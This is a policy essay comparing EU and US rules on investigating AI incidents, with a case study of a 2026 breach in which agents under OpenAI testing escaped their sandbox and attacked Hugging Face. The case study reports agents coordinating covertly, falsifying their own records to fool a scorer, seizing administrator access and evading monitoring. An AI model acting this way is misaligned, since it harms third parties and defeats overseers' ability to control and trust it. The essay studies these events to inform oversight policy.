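# Automatic or Discretionary Investigation of AI Incidents

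## What an investigation trigger is and what the alternatives are

An investigation trigger is a rule, set in advance, that obliges someone to act when a specified kind of event happens. Aviation has long had such rules, so nobody has to persuade a minister or a manufacturer that an airliner crash should be investigated. Artificial intelligence has few of them. When a user dies after months of conversation with a chatbot, a model in testing proves able to help with a biological weapon, or an employee alleges that a company hid a safety failure, the company itself often decides whether anyone outside it will examine what happened. The question is whether the law should require an independent investigation to open by default after certain events, or let authorities decide case by case.

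The question became more urgent in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision) began to cause trouble outside the companies that built them. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (Zaheed Kara, September 2026), a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, lists agents that broke out of test environments to infiltrate other companies and agents that tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. In the best-known case, agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, in July. A commentary in Fortune (2026) observed that the public knew of such failures only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would otherwise have found or confirmed them.

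An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or escaped the limits that its developer or user had set. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, an agent with permission to organize a hospital's files might queue the patient records for deletion, and a clerk might notice in time. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead count near misses as one kind of incident and "harm events" as the other, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. Whether a rule covers both matters more than which terms it uses, because whether an error becomes an incident or a near miss often depends on luck. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect data on both accidents and near misses to study single cases and to look for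 patterns across many.

An investigation is independent if the company under investigation does not employ, pay or select the investigators and does not limit what they may examine. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models for dangerous capabilities, to conduct a review. The reviewers were outsiders with a reputation to protect, but OpenAI had picked them, and their remit excluded parts of the incident. According to Fortune (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

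### Reporting, reviewing and investigating

Public debate about AI incidents often conflates three duties that fall on different parties. A duty to report requires the company to tell an authority that an incident happened. A duty to review requires the authority to read the report and decide what to do about it. A duty to investigate requires someone to find out why the incident happened, with enough access to check the company's account.

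A law can impose the duty to report without imposing either of the others. California's frontier AI statute, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces. The report can be brief. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, points out in a set of proposed amendments that the statute doesn't let the office demand a technical investigation or even a follow-up report. The office could therefore receive a complete report of a serious incident on time and still have no way under SB 53 to learn what caused it.

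Wei and Heim treat "post-reporting actions" as a separate design choice, whose four options are sharing the information, disclosing it publicly, auditing the company, or taking regulatory action. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, makes a similar distinction in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It warns that being able to receive reports does not give an institution the capacity to act on them. But the Forum uses "response" to mean containing an incident and recovering from it, work that the developer's own staff mostly lead. A company can contain an incident without anyone outside learning why it happened.

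### Four designs, from loose to strict

Under full discretion, an investigation opens only if an authority or the company wants one. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, OpenAI invited reviewers, though no rule required it to.

Under mandatory referral, the organisation involved must report the event to an outside body, which is free to decide how far to investigate. Police forces in England and Wales must make such a referral when someone dies after contact with officers.

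Under a rebuttable default, an investigation opens unless a named official gives written reasons not to open it. For example, if a model crossed its developer's threshold for help with biological weapons, an investigation would begin unless that official signed an explanation of why the result did not merit one.

Strict automatic investigation also removes the official's choice. International aviation rules require the state where an airliner crashes to open an investigation, whatever its government expects the investigators to find.

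The largest step on this scale is from mandatory referral to the rebuttable default, because it changes what happens when an agency does nothing. If an overworked or timid agency never acts on a referred case, there is no investigation, and no one has to defend that outcome. With a rebuttable default, the investigation goes ahead unless an official refuses it under their own name.

Even the strict design need only settle whether an investigation opens, not how deep it goes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months but suggests that narrower first inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. A rule could therefore require a short inquiry every time and leave the full one to judgement.

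Investigators' powers are a separate matter from what triggers an investigation. LawAI wants California to let its Office of Emergency Services demand documents, require witnesses to testify, order a developer to look into particular questions, bring in outside experts to inspect the systems involved, and publish what it learns. These powers would be strong, but the office would still choose when to use them. If an automatic trigger came without such powers, investigators would have to open a case but rely on what the company chose to hand over.

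### The case for deciding in advance

The people who decide whether to investigate may have reasons not to. A developer that investigates its own failure creates documents that plaintiffs and regulators can later use, and it may find a flaw that delays a product. LawAI notes a similar problem in SB 53. Large developers send the state summaries of whatever assessments of internal risk they have carried out, so a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly. An agency that approved a system, or that exists partly to attract AI companies to its state, also has some reason to hope that a failure was minor. Even a busy manager acting in good faith will see little point in an outside investigation if they believe the engineers have already found the bug.

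However, a trigger helps only with events that somebody has noticed. Kara observes that the incidents of 2026 became known through independent research, government evaluators, the companies whose systems the agents breached, and disclosures by AI firms. A company that fears an automatic investigation might monitor its models less closely, so LawAI pairs its wider reporting rules with a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

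Evidence can also be lost over time. According to The Decoder, METR thinks that investigators need to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier episodes of the same kind. A developer that retires a model or deletes logs on its usual schedule can make this work impossible without meaning to hide anything. The systems under investigation may also tamper with evidence. LawAI notes that some agents in the Hugging Face breach falsified their own transcripts, and METR warned in October 2026 about AI systems that cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

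Strictly, the decay of evidence supports an automatic duty to preserve it, which the law could impose without any duty to investigate. LawAI proposes that developers keep evidence of an incident for five years, and Kara wants the rules to specify which data they must keep. Preserving evidence would leave time to decide carefully whether to investigate. It works less well for people's memories, and investigators could not learn from a stored model why a team ignored an alert.

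A trigger also affects which incidents get examined, because it selects them by criteria set before anyone knows whom they would embarrass. Without a rule, attention tends to go to incidents the press has already covered. IAPP reported that Senator Josh Hawley wrote to OpenAI about plans for a Senate subcommittee to investigate the Hugging Face breach and asked the company 16 questions. Few other incidents have drawn comparable attention. In May 2026 METR published a report documenting 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including escapes from test environments and attempts to hide what the agent had done. If investigators study only incidents with a famous victim or a dramatic story, they may miss a widespread but less striking fault.

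### The case for leaving room to choose

Investigators are scarce. Three people reviewed the incidents at OpenAI, two from METR and one on contract from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days on the premises, according to their own account as reposted by beSpacific (2026), and concentrated on one week in July, leaving out earlier incidents from training. If three investigators spent a month on each of METR's 44 cases, the incidents in that one report would take eleven person-years. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million, partly for investigating incidents, but people who understand how these models are trained and don't work for a developer will take longer to find. A rule requiring them to investigate every qualifying event could leave them no time for the most important one.

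A list can also omit kinds of incident that nobody anticipated, since, as Wei and Heim point out, models can show new capabilities after release. SB 53 has already had this problem. California officials said that the Hugging Face breach, perhaps the most discussed AI incident of the year, did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. An investigation trigger built on the same definition would not have applied either. This is a good reason to keep a discretionary power alongside any list, but a weaker reason to have no list, because the problem was a definition that mostly required physical harm to have occurred, and legislators can rewrite it. LawAI suggests letting the Office of Emergency Services add categories by regulation, without a new statute.

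Many events that look alarming turn out to be trivial. A model may take a forbidden action because it misread an ambiguous instruction. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an Alignment Forum post about how to investigate such behaviour, states that when researchers have investigated worrying cases in the literature, they have largely found benign explanations. Defenders of discretion can fairly cite this as evidence that many investigations would be wasted effort. But researchers found those explanations by investigating, so the finding supports a quick first inquiry more than no inquiry. The post itself argues for more follow-up work, because a bad action alone cannot show whether a model knowingly acted against its developer's wishes.

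The objection I would expect to trouble a legislator most concerns candour.

If every report sets off an investigation, a company has a reason to report less. Wei and Heim found that systems which try to serve both learning and accountability are rare in practice, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. People who fear a fine, for example, do not volunteer their mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues that voluntary exchanges between companies quickly lose value once participants expect penalties or lawsuits. Kara proposes piloting safe harbours, which protect a company that reports early and frankly. Another option is to keep investigators separate from the officials who punish, so that an inquiry takes up the company's time and causes some embarrassment but does not lead straight to a fine.

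### Who wants what

Kara's GovAI brief comes closest to an automatic rule. It recommends requiring independent investigations of "sufficiently serious incidents and near misses", and extending mandatory reports to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The requirement would be an automatic trigger if a statute listed the serious events beforehand, but investigations would still be discretionary if an official judged seriousness after each incident. Kara also wants developers to plan repairs and someone to check that they make them.

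The idea of a standing investigator predates the events of 2026. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Dixon and Frase (2024) proposed an independent agency that would investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and recommend safety measures. They took the model from transport, where investigative boards look for causes and regulators build on the findings. The proposed reporting system would combine mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports.

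METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them closely. As The Decoder describes it, METR is recommending a practice that a developer could decline to adopt. METR has unusual knowledge of what such investigations require, but it also has a stake in whether companies adopt the practice, because it would be an obvious candidate to conduct them.

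The framework that Michelle Sipics wrote for the Aspen Policy Academy, a policy training programme, relies more on cooperation. StateScoop's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* described it in April 2026. Sipics designed it for Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which gives selected companies relief from some rules while they test products under the state's supervision. Officials, developers and industry experts would investigate failures together to prevent future ones, and participating companies would pledge to publish the findings. Utah can offer regulatory relief in return for the pledge. A state without such a bargain would have less leverage over a company that preferred to stay silent, and a joint inquiry that includes the developer is not strictly independent.

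The Frontier Model Forum wants the narrowest reporting requirement. It asks for precise definitions of reportable incidents, based on concrete thresholds or categories of harm and drafted with input from the companies that must report. It would leave most near misses and early warning signs to voluntary channels, and its recommendations do not include independent investigation. The companies behind the Forum are the ones that would face investigation, but its concern about the number of reports is reasonable, since a serious report is easier to miss among many minor ones.

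The Forum and Kara disagree most clearly about near misses. Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reporting in healthcare left incidents missing and produced data that nobody could compare. This is some evidence against using voluntary channels as the only source of information about near misses, but it does not show how many of the reported near misses should be investigated.

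## What AI laws and bills require after an incident

Recent AI laws and bills in Europe and the United States specify which incidents a company must report, to whom and how quickly, but are much less specific about who must find out why an incident happened. European law requires the company whose system was involved to investigate. The main American laws and bills require officials to read the company's report and let them decide what to do next. Neither approach requires anyone outside the company to investigate.

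### Europe makes the company investigate itself

Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, as well as AI built into regulated products. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must report any "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority (the national body that polices unsafe products) in the country where it happened. The definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of four results:

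- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Since one of these must actually have happened, near misses don't count.

A provider normally has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and to two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", a breach of the law that affects people in several countries. Within these limits, the provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. If a system that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack low in the queue and the caller dies, the provider is the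 first to judge whether the ranking might have contributed. It may send an incomplete report while it finds out more.

After reporting an incident, the provider must "without delay, perform the necessary investigations", which include a risk assessment and corrective action. The investigation is automatic because no official has to ask for it, but the investigators work for the provider. To preserve evidence, the Act requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, but the provider does not need their permission.

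The market surveillance authority must also take "appropriate measures" within seven days of the notification. These fall under the EU's general product safety rules and can include ordering a recall or withdrawal, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025). National authorities must notify the European Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they have acted on it. A recall protects other users, but an authority can order one without learning why the system failed, and seven days will rarely be long enough to find out. Article 73 does not require the authority to investigate the cause itself or to publish what the provider found.

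Article 73 requires providers of AI-enabled medical devices, and of certain systems already subject to equivalent EU reporting rules, to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Other laws govern the rest of their incidents.

It is also unclear when the reporting duty begins to apply. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new application dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Yet an online edition of the EU AI Act's *Article 73* still lists 2 August 2026 as the article's starting date. Even if that date stands, the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect until the rules for those systems apply. The European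 Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for issuing guidance. It opened a consultation that September on a draft with definitions, practical examples and a reporting template.

### The separate European rules for general-purpose models

A different provision, Article 55(1)(c), covers the models behind the best-known chatbots and agents. It requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, to "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office (the Commission unit that supervises these models) and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

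The article sets no deadline in days, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to show compliance, does. Signatories commit to sending an initial report within two days of learning of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harms. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Code calls for a root cause analysis, but again the company writes it. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat filing a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

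Incidents in 2026 were the first test of these rules. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, though Hennis questioned whether the Act required one (*OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). In August the Commission used its new enforcement powers for the first time, demanding information from leading developers about safety, cybersecurity and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). By October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked other firms, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin added that lawyers disagreed about how far the Act reached.

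*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. This scrutiny comes from a public body that the companies did not choose, and it goes further than anything American law has so far produced. But the Commission began it at its own discretion. Article 92 of the Act states that the Commission "may" evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to help, but does not specify when it must. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to ensure that the information requests led to evaluations and, if necessary, to fines or removal from the market. Under an automatic rule, the groups would not have needed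 to ask for the evaluations.

### California asks for a short report and an official to read it

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" for four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or alters or steals them, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
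- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

Only the deception category can apply before anyone has suffered harm, which helps explain why the Hugging Face breach did not qualify. The death of one user after long conversations with a chatbot would also fall outside the definition, unless the developer had lost control of the model.

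According to the text at CounselStack, the developer's report needs to contain only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of the model. Members of the public can also submit reports. The Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers but only "may review" those from the public. A company that found another company's agent inside its network would presumably report as a member of the public, so the office would not have to read its report.

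Even for developers' reports, the statute doesn't specify what a review involves, so an official could comply by reading a report carefully and filing it.

Very little of the reported information becomes public. The CounselStack text exempts incident reports from California's public records law, though the office or the Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. From 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information. Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, anonymising their incidents will probably require removing the technical details that other developers could learn from.

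In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) describes the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. The immediate aim is to collect evidence for later policy. Starting with reports is sensible when nobody knows how many incidents to expect, and it would help a legislature estimate a future investigator's workload. Even so, in November 2026 Ziosi wrote that California needed, among other things, to get sufficient information about serious incidents to the government.

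New York has adopted a similar framework in the RAISE Act, as has Illinois in SB 315, and both use the same category of critical safety incident. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

### The FRONTIER Act comes closest to an outside inquiry

Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, with Democrat Lori Trahan among its original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create national rules for frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's four categories but removes the requirement of death or injury from two of them, so a stolen model or an escaped agent would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define "loss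 of control", so a developer that shut down a runaway agent within an hour could argue that it had never lost control.

A developer would have to report an incident within 72 hours after it "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who "shall review" those from developers and "may review" those from the public, as in California. Congress and the President would receive an annual summary, again anonymised and aggregated.

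The bill goes beyond state law in its use of outside verifiers. It would require the largest developers, those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, to retain a licensed "independent verification organization" that reports on their safety practices at least every six months. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary "may require" an extra assessment.

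Changing that "may" to "shall" would create a limited automatic trigger. The FRONTIER Act defines an assessment as a review of whether the developer's safety framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. A verifier could complete one without reconstructing the incident or running the model that caused it. The developer also hires the verifier, and smaller frontier developers would be exempt. To require a true investigation, a drafter would also have to change the definition of an assessment.

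Two of the verifier's duties would be automatic. If new information showed that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then decide whether to suspend or restrict the model by emergency order. A first, provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. Both duties depend on the verifier's own conclusions about risk, so an incident it considered minor would trigger neither. An emergency order could also stop a dangerous model without anyone finding out how it became dangerous.

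The FRONTIER Act has two drawbacks for anyone who wants a stronger trigger. First, it covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, they would not have to report incidents involving those models. Second, the bill would prevent states from imposing new obligations on developers in several areas, including incident reporting and outside assessment of catastrophic risk. It would probably displace California's incident rules and stop the state from adding an investigation requirement. States would keep their generally applicable laws and those that protect minors, which could still apply after a teenager's death.

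### The AI Incident Reporting Act reaches test results and luck

A second bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), is broader. The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover, based on capability or other thresholds. A covered developer would have to report a listed event within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that it had occurred.

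Several of the listed events are behaviours, such as a model trying to deceive its evaluators, resist being shut down, gain access it doesn't have or copy its weights out of a test environment. Others are capabilities, so a developer would have to report that a model could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and in some circumstances that it could speed up AI research. The developer could therefore have to report a test result before the model had done anything wrong. Article 73 and SB 53 do not treat such a result as an incident.

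The bill exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, as long as the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't indicate how the model would act in production. To apply that last condition, the developer has to make a difficult scientific judgement about its own model, and it has an interest in concluding that the behaviour is exempt.

The near-miss clause covers a listed incident that was reasonably likely to happen and would have posed a serious risk, but failed to happen only for reasons unrelated to the developer's safeguards. For example, if a model gave someone usable instructions for making a pathogen, but the person lacked the laboratory skills to follow them, the developer would have to report it. If the developer's own filter had blocked the answer, this clause would not apply. This distinction keeps the number of reports down and focuses them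 on cases where the safeguards contributed nothing. It also leaves out cases where a safeguard worked only at the last moment, though engineers might learn just as much from them.

Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act has the strongest investigative powers of the American texts. The Secretary could demand records, subpoena witnesses, take testimony under oath and conduct investigations. But the bill grants these powers "to enforce this section", and the section is about reporting. An investigator could establish that a developer had reported late or left something out. This might reveal a good deal about the incident itself, because a report must include any known safeguard failures and other information about causes. But the Secretary would have little reason to use the powers on a developer that reported promptly and fully, however serious the incident. The bill would also exempt reports from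 public disclosure, though certain congressional leaders would learn within 48 hours about any report that described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm.

Neither bill has made much progress. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the 11 would require incident reporting and outside audits of advanced AI developers. Democrats then won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to Uuk, citing the Financial Times. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will expire, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them under new Democratic committee chairs.

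### How the rules treat a death, a test result and an allegation

European law can require a company to investigate a death that its AI system contributed to, but only if the system is in a high-risk category. A companion chatbot does not obviously belong to any of the fields that Cuatrecasas lists, though its developer might still have to report the death under the rules for general-purpose models. If a model crosses a danger threshold in testing, only Moran's bill would clearly require the result itself to be reported. An employee's allegation that a company hid a safety failure is not in itself an incident under any of these texts, although California has a separate channel for such reports.

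The table compares the main texts. The two federal entries describe bills, not laws.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline for the report | Who must investigate | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 73 | Death, serious harm, infrastructure disruption or rights breach linked to a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | The provider | No publication required |
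| EU, Article 55 and the Code of Practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | The provider, through a root cause analysis; the Commission may evaluate the model | No publication of incident reports required |
| California, SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident, two of which require death or injury | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Nobody; the state must review the developer's report | Annual anonymised totals from 2027 |
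| FRONTIER Act | The same four kinds, without the injury requirement | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Nobody; the Under Secretary may require an outside assessment of the largest developers | Annual anonymised summary to Congress and the President from 2028 |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Listed behaviours, dangerous capabilities and some near misses | 7 days, or sooner if serious harm is imminent or ongoing | Nobody; the Secretary may investigate compliance with the reporting duty | Reports exempt from disclosure; some notices to congressional leaders |

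## The Hugging Face breach and the review that followed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. No American law clearly required anyone to find out why. OpenAI invited outside reviewers and agreed on terms with them, while state and federal officials each decided whether to investigate. The case is a fairly easy test of discretionary investigation, because the incident was famous and OpenAI cooperated with the reviewers it had invited.

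### What happened and who noticed

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) to contain them. The agents reached the internet from 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, played a smaller part. The California State Assembly's briefing paper *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) quotes a Politico article that put the number of hacking actions at 17,600.

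Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous agent, but did not say whose. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and staff investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. The company went about a week without knowing that its agents had broken into another firm (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

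A reporting period that starts when the developer discovers the incident could therefore not have begun before 20 July, but Hugging Face knew about the attack by 16 July. If a victim's report could open an investigation, an official might have asked every large developer four days earlier to check its logs.

### Why the law arguably did not require a report

The breach injured nobody, so it could count as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53 only through the deception category. An incident must meet all three of that category's conditions, which Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

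Arnold and Llerena thought it possible that the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but in July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception arguably did not apply, since OpenAI had set up the test to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest condition to satisfy, because an incident with limited costs and no injuries is far less severe than the disasters the statute describes.

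They concluded only that it was unclear whether the law applied, whereas state officials said the breach fell below the threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, blamed Governor Gavin Newsom's decision to veto an earlier bill and sign this narrower one.

Evidence that emerged in late August strengthened the argument for deception. The report of the outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that at least a fifth of the agents studied showed interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% falsified some entries, though only in small trials. But these agents were trying to fool the test's automated scorer, and the reviewers found few attempts to deceive people.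 A lawyer could still dispute whether a scorer counts as a developer's "controls or monitoring", especially as OpenAI had never switched on the particular check that the agents were trying to avoid.

The facts needed to apply SB 53 thus came out five weeks after OpenAI's announcement, through an inquiry that SB 53 did not require. Arnold and Llerena object that this is circular, since the purpose of a report is to produce such facts. A drafter can avoid the problem by basing a trigger on something observable on the first day, such as an agent operating inside another company's systems without permission. Investigators can then work out whether the agent meant to deceive anyone and how much the risk has grown.

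Even a mandatory report would have added little, because OpenAI had already volunteered the kind of short summary that SB 53 requires. Arnold and Llerena wanted to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, how OpenAI had detected the breach, and whether similar incidents had happened before.

### The inquiry by METR and Redwood Research

By 24 July OpenAI had promised a public technical report and a review with external advisers, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 29 July it reached a separate agreement with METR and Redwood Research for the three-person inquiry. The reviewers took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free in their analysis, and they valued that use at about $400,000.

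The agreement allowed seven questions. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents received, what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. It also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records the reviewers read came from the final week.

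The reviewers could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its planned repairs. They also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR thinks investigators should run the main model, but the reviewers could not, because OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model even from its own researchers.

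The reviewers found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The reviewers also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it.

The inquiry also corrected the public account of the motive. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer might detect their cheating. Early reports had assumed that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, but they had already worked out how to produce answers. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, a flaw that the test's creators estimate affects 30–40% of its target programs. A company that believed the early reports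 might have guarded the answers more closely, which would have left the actual motive in place.

Some of these findings rest on weak methods. The records were so long that the reviewers had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent's summary did not make clear that an act it described was deceptive. The reviewers did not notice their own agents lying deliberately, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

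### What OpenAI's own report added

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day as the outside review. The report covers the months before the attack and the week after it, which the reviewers had to leave out.

Agents in training began leaving one another messages in May. Around 26 May an internal team noticed some of this activity and saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a run of ExploitGym in which agents were using an internal service to communicate and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, staff discovered that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents in those evaluations found another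 way onto the internet.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. On 19 July they gained extensive control over part of its research infrastructure, and agents running on a different unreleased model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

The decisions of 27 June and 5–7 July probably matter more than the attack itself for preventing a repeat. Staff had evidence that the agents were escaping their limits, yet the evaluations continued or soon resumed. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication at the time. An outside investigator would want to know who saw the evidence, how they interpreted it and whether pressure to finish the tests influenced the decisions.

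Nobody independent has published an answer. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate its key findings, but they were working for OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement excluded checking its claims. Forlini noted that the report omitted the specific prompt OpenAI had given the agents and was less technical than the account Hugging Face published in July.

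### How far the reviewers could act independently

Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive on 9 September. Citing The New York Times, he said that the company had dictated the terms of the audit, and he asked whether it had denied the reviewers any information they requested. He also said that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website. The posts came from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew about this by June. If they are right, the agreement excluded one of the most important questions, which was whether the breach was part of a wider pattern.

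Arnold and Llerena made a more general criticism in The Guardian, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*. They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published review except the general scope and terms of the work. The reviewers quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning in a private version, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the text noted it. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand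 by their conclusions.

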